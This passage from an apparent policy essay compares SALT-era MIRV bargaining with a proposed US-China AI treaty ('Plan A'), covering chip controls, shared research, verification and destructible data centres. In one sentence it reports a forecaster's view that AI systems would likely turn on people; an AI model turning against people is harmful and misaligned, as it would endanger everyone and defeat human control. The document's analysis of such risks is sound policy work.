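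The critics were right about the Soviet response. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975, each about five years after the United States. It could eventually put ten warheads on each of 308 heavy missiles, or 3,080 in all. With this one type of missile, it could aim nearly three warheads at each of the 1,054 silos for US land-based missiles. In late 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

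The five-year term gave the two governments a chance to correct the omission, but only after the American bargaining advantage had shrunk. At Vladivostok in November 1974, they agreed on an equal ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers for each side. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the Senate never ratified, kept that figure. A leader that expects its lead to shrink gains most by bargaining early, and the United States had more to trade away in 1970 than in 1974.

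For AI, the warning applies most clearly to treaties that count chips but not algorithms. If algorithms spread, the leader loses its advantage in them, and the follower may combine them with its own strengths, as the Soviet Union combined MIRVs with its heavy missiles. For China, those strengths could be its factories and plentiful energy. However, MIRVs did not help engineers design better MIRVs, so the case is no guide to a lead that grows because AI helps to improve AI. Flight tests were also visible from a distance, whereas a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre.

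### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for an AI treaty, Plan A, uses most of these devices. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict it. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's researchers put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

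*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes terms under which the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. They set a ceiling on AI ability and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. The resulting AI systems are available to everyone, and other countries get data centres and a share of the wealth for joining.

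Companies must also publish their research methods. In the interview, Kokotajlo describes this as a serious concession by the United States, which gives up its lead in algorithms and gets a guaranteed advantage in computing power in return. The exchange protects China against a compounding US lead, since China can read the published methods. It gives the United States some protection against its lead eroding, but only in chips. Unlike in SALT I, the leader gives up the advantage most likely to leak, its algorithms, and keeps its advantage in chips, which can be counted.

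#### Whether both forecasts allow it

Plan A assumes that by 2029 the United States will have a large lead, which its chips will widen. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China would then welcome an enforced tie. But Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders currently believe that time is on their side and take the danger of losing control of AI less seriously. He expects them to refuse as long as they hold both views. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, doubts that a rising power would accept such intrusive terms to avoid a defeat it doesn't foresee. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more.

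That reply covers a change in the facts, but a treaty depends on what each side believes. If the Americans still expect the lead to grow and the Chinese still expect it to fade, neither has a strong reason to sign, whatever the true trend is. Plan A has no terms that depend on whose forecast proves right, so it would have to rely on both sides' fear of the race itself.

The two-period model gives a rough estimate of how dangerous the United States would have to think racing is before it signed. Suppose it expects 80 points from racing and 60 from Plan A. With the ordinary costs of racing, 80 points later are worth 72 now. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A, which reduces its 60 points to 51. The United States should sign only if it thinks racing carries at least a 29 percent chance of catastrophe. Kokotajlo would sign easily, because he thinks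 AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, but a president who put the risk at 10 percent would refuse.

#### Whether it would hold

Chips would accumulate while the treaty lasted, making a later race faster. In Kokotajlo's example, countries that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 are perhaps a month away after adding chips for four years. Plan A proposes making new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a code that the other's new chips need to keep working, or each could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If the treaty collapsed, both would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start.

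This is bargaining over future power in Chadefaux's sense, and it protects whichever side would have gained less from the new chips. It also gives each government a weapon. According to the critique, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear deterrence relies on clear warning signs, such as missiles on radar, but experts may disagree about whether a rival's research has become dangerous.

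The critique mainly objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disagreements. In the scenario, when regulators dispute a Chinese advance in 2031, the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree, and each country's influence depends on its bargaining power. The forecasts therefore matter again, because a government that expects to gain influence would expect future rulings to go its way, while one that expects to lose influence would want fixed rules before it signed.

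Hidden chips are a smaller threat if the estimates in *Introducing Plan A* are right. It expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest to need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Smuggling could undermine the inspections, though. Kokotajlo notes that Beijing can't prove it has declared all the chips in China if it doesn't know where they all are. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that both sides would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the original declarations. By the Plan A project's own assessment, some core work on verification has not begun or is behind schedule.

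Kokotajlo says the concessions are open to negotiation, so the two governments could add a bet to the plan. They could let the chip ratio depend on how many advanced chips Chinese factories make by a review in 2033, since publishing all research would make the capability gap useless as a measure. China might get 30 chips for every 100 American ones if output were below an agreed level, and 70 if it were above. An American official who expects Chinese factories to lag would expect China to get 30, while a Chinese official who shares Liang's hopes would expect 70. Joint control of the chip supply would make the output fairly easy to check. But China would have a reason to expand its factories as fast as possible, and with more chips, a country that cheated could break out faster. That would bring forward the date at which, according to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause is no longer worth the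 cost of monitoring it.
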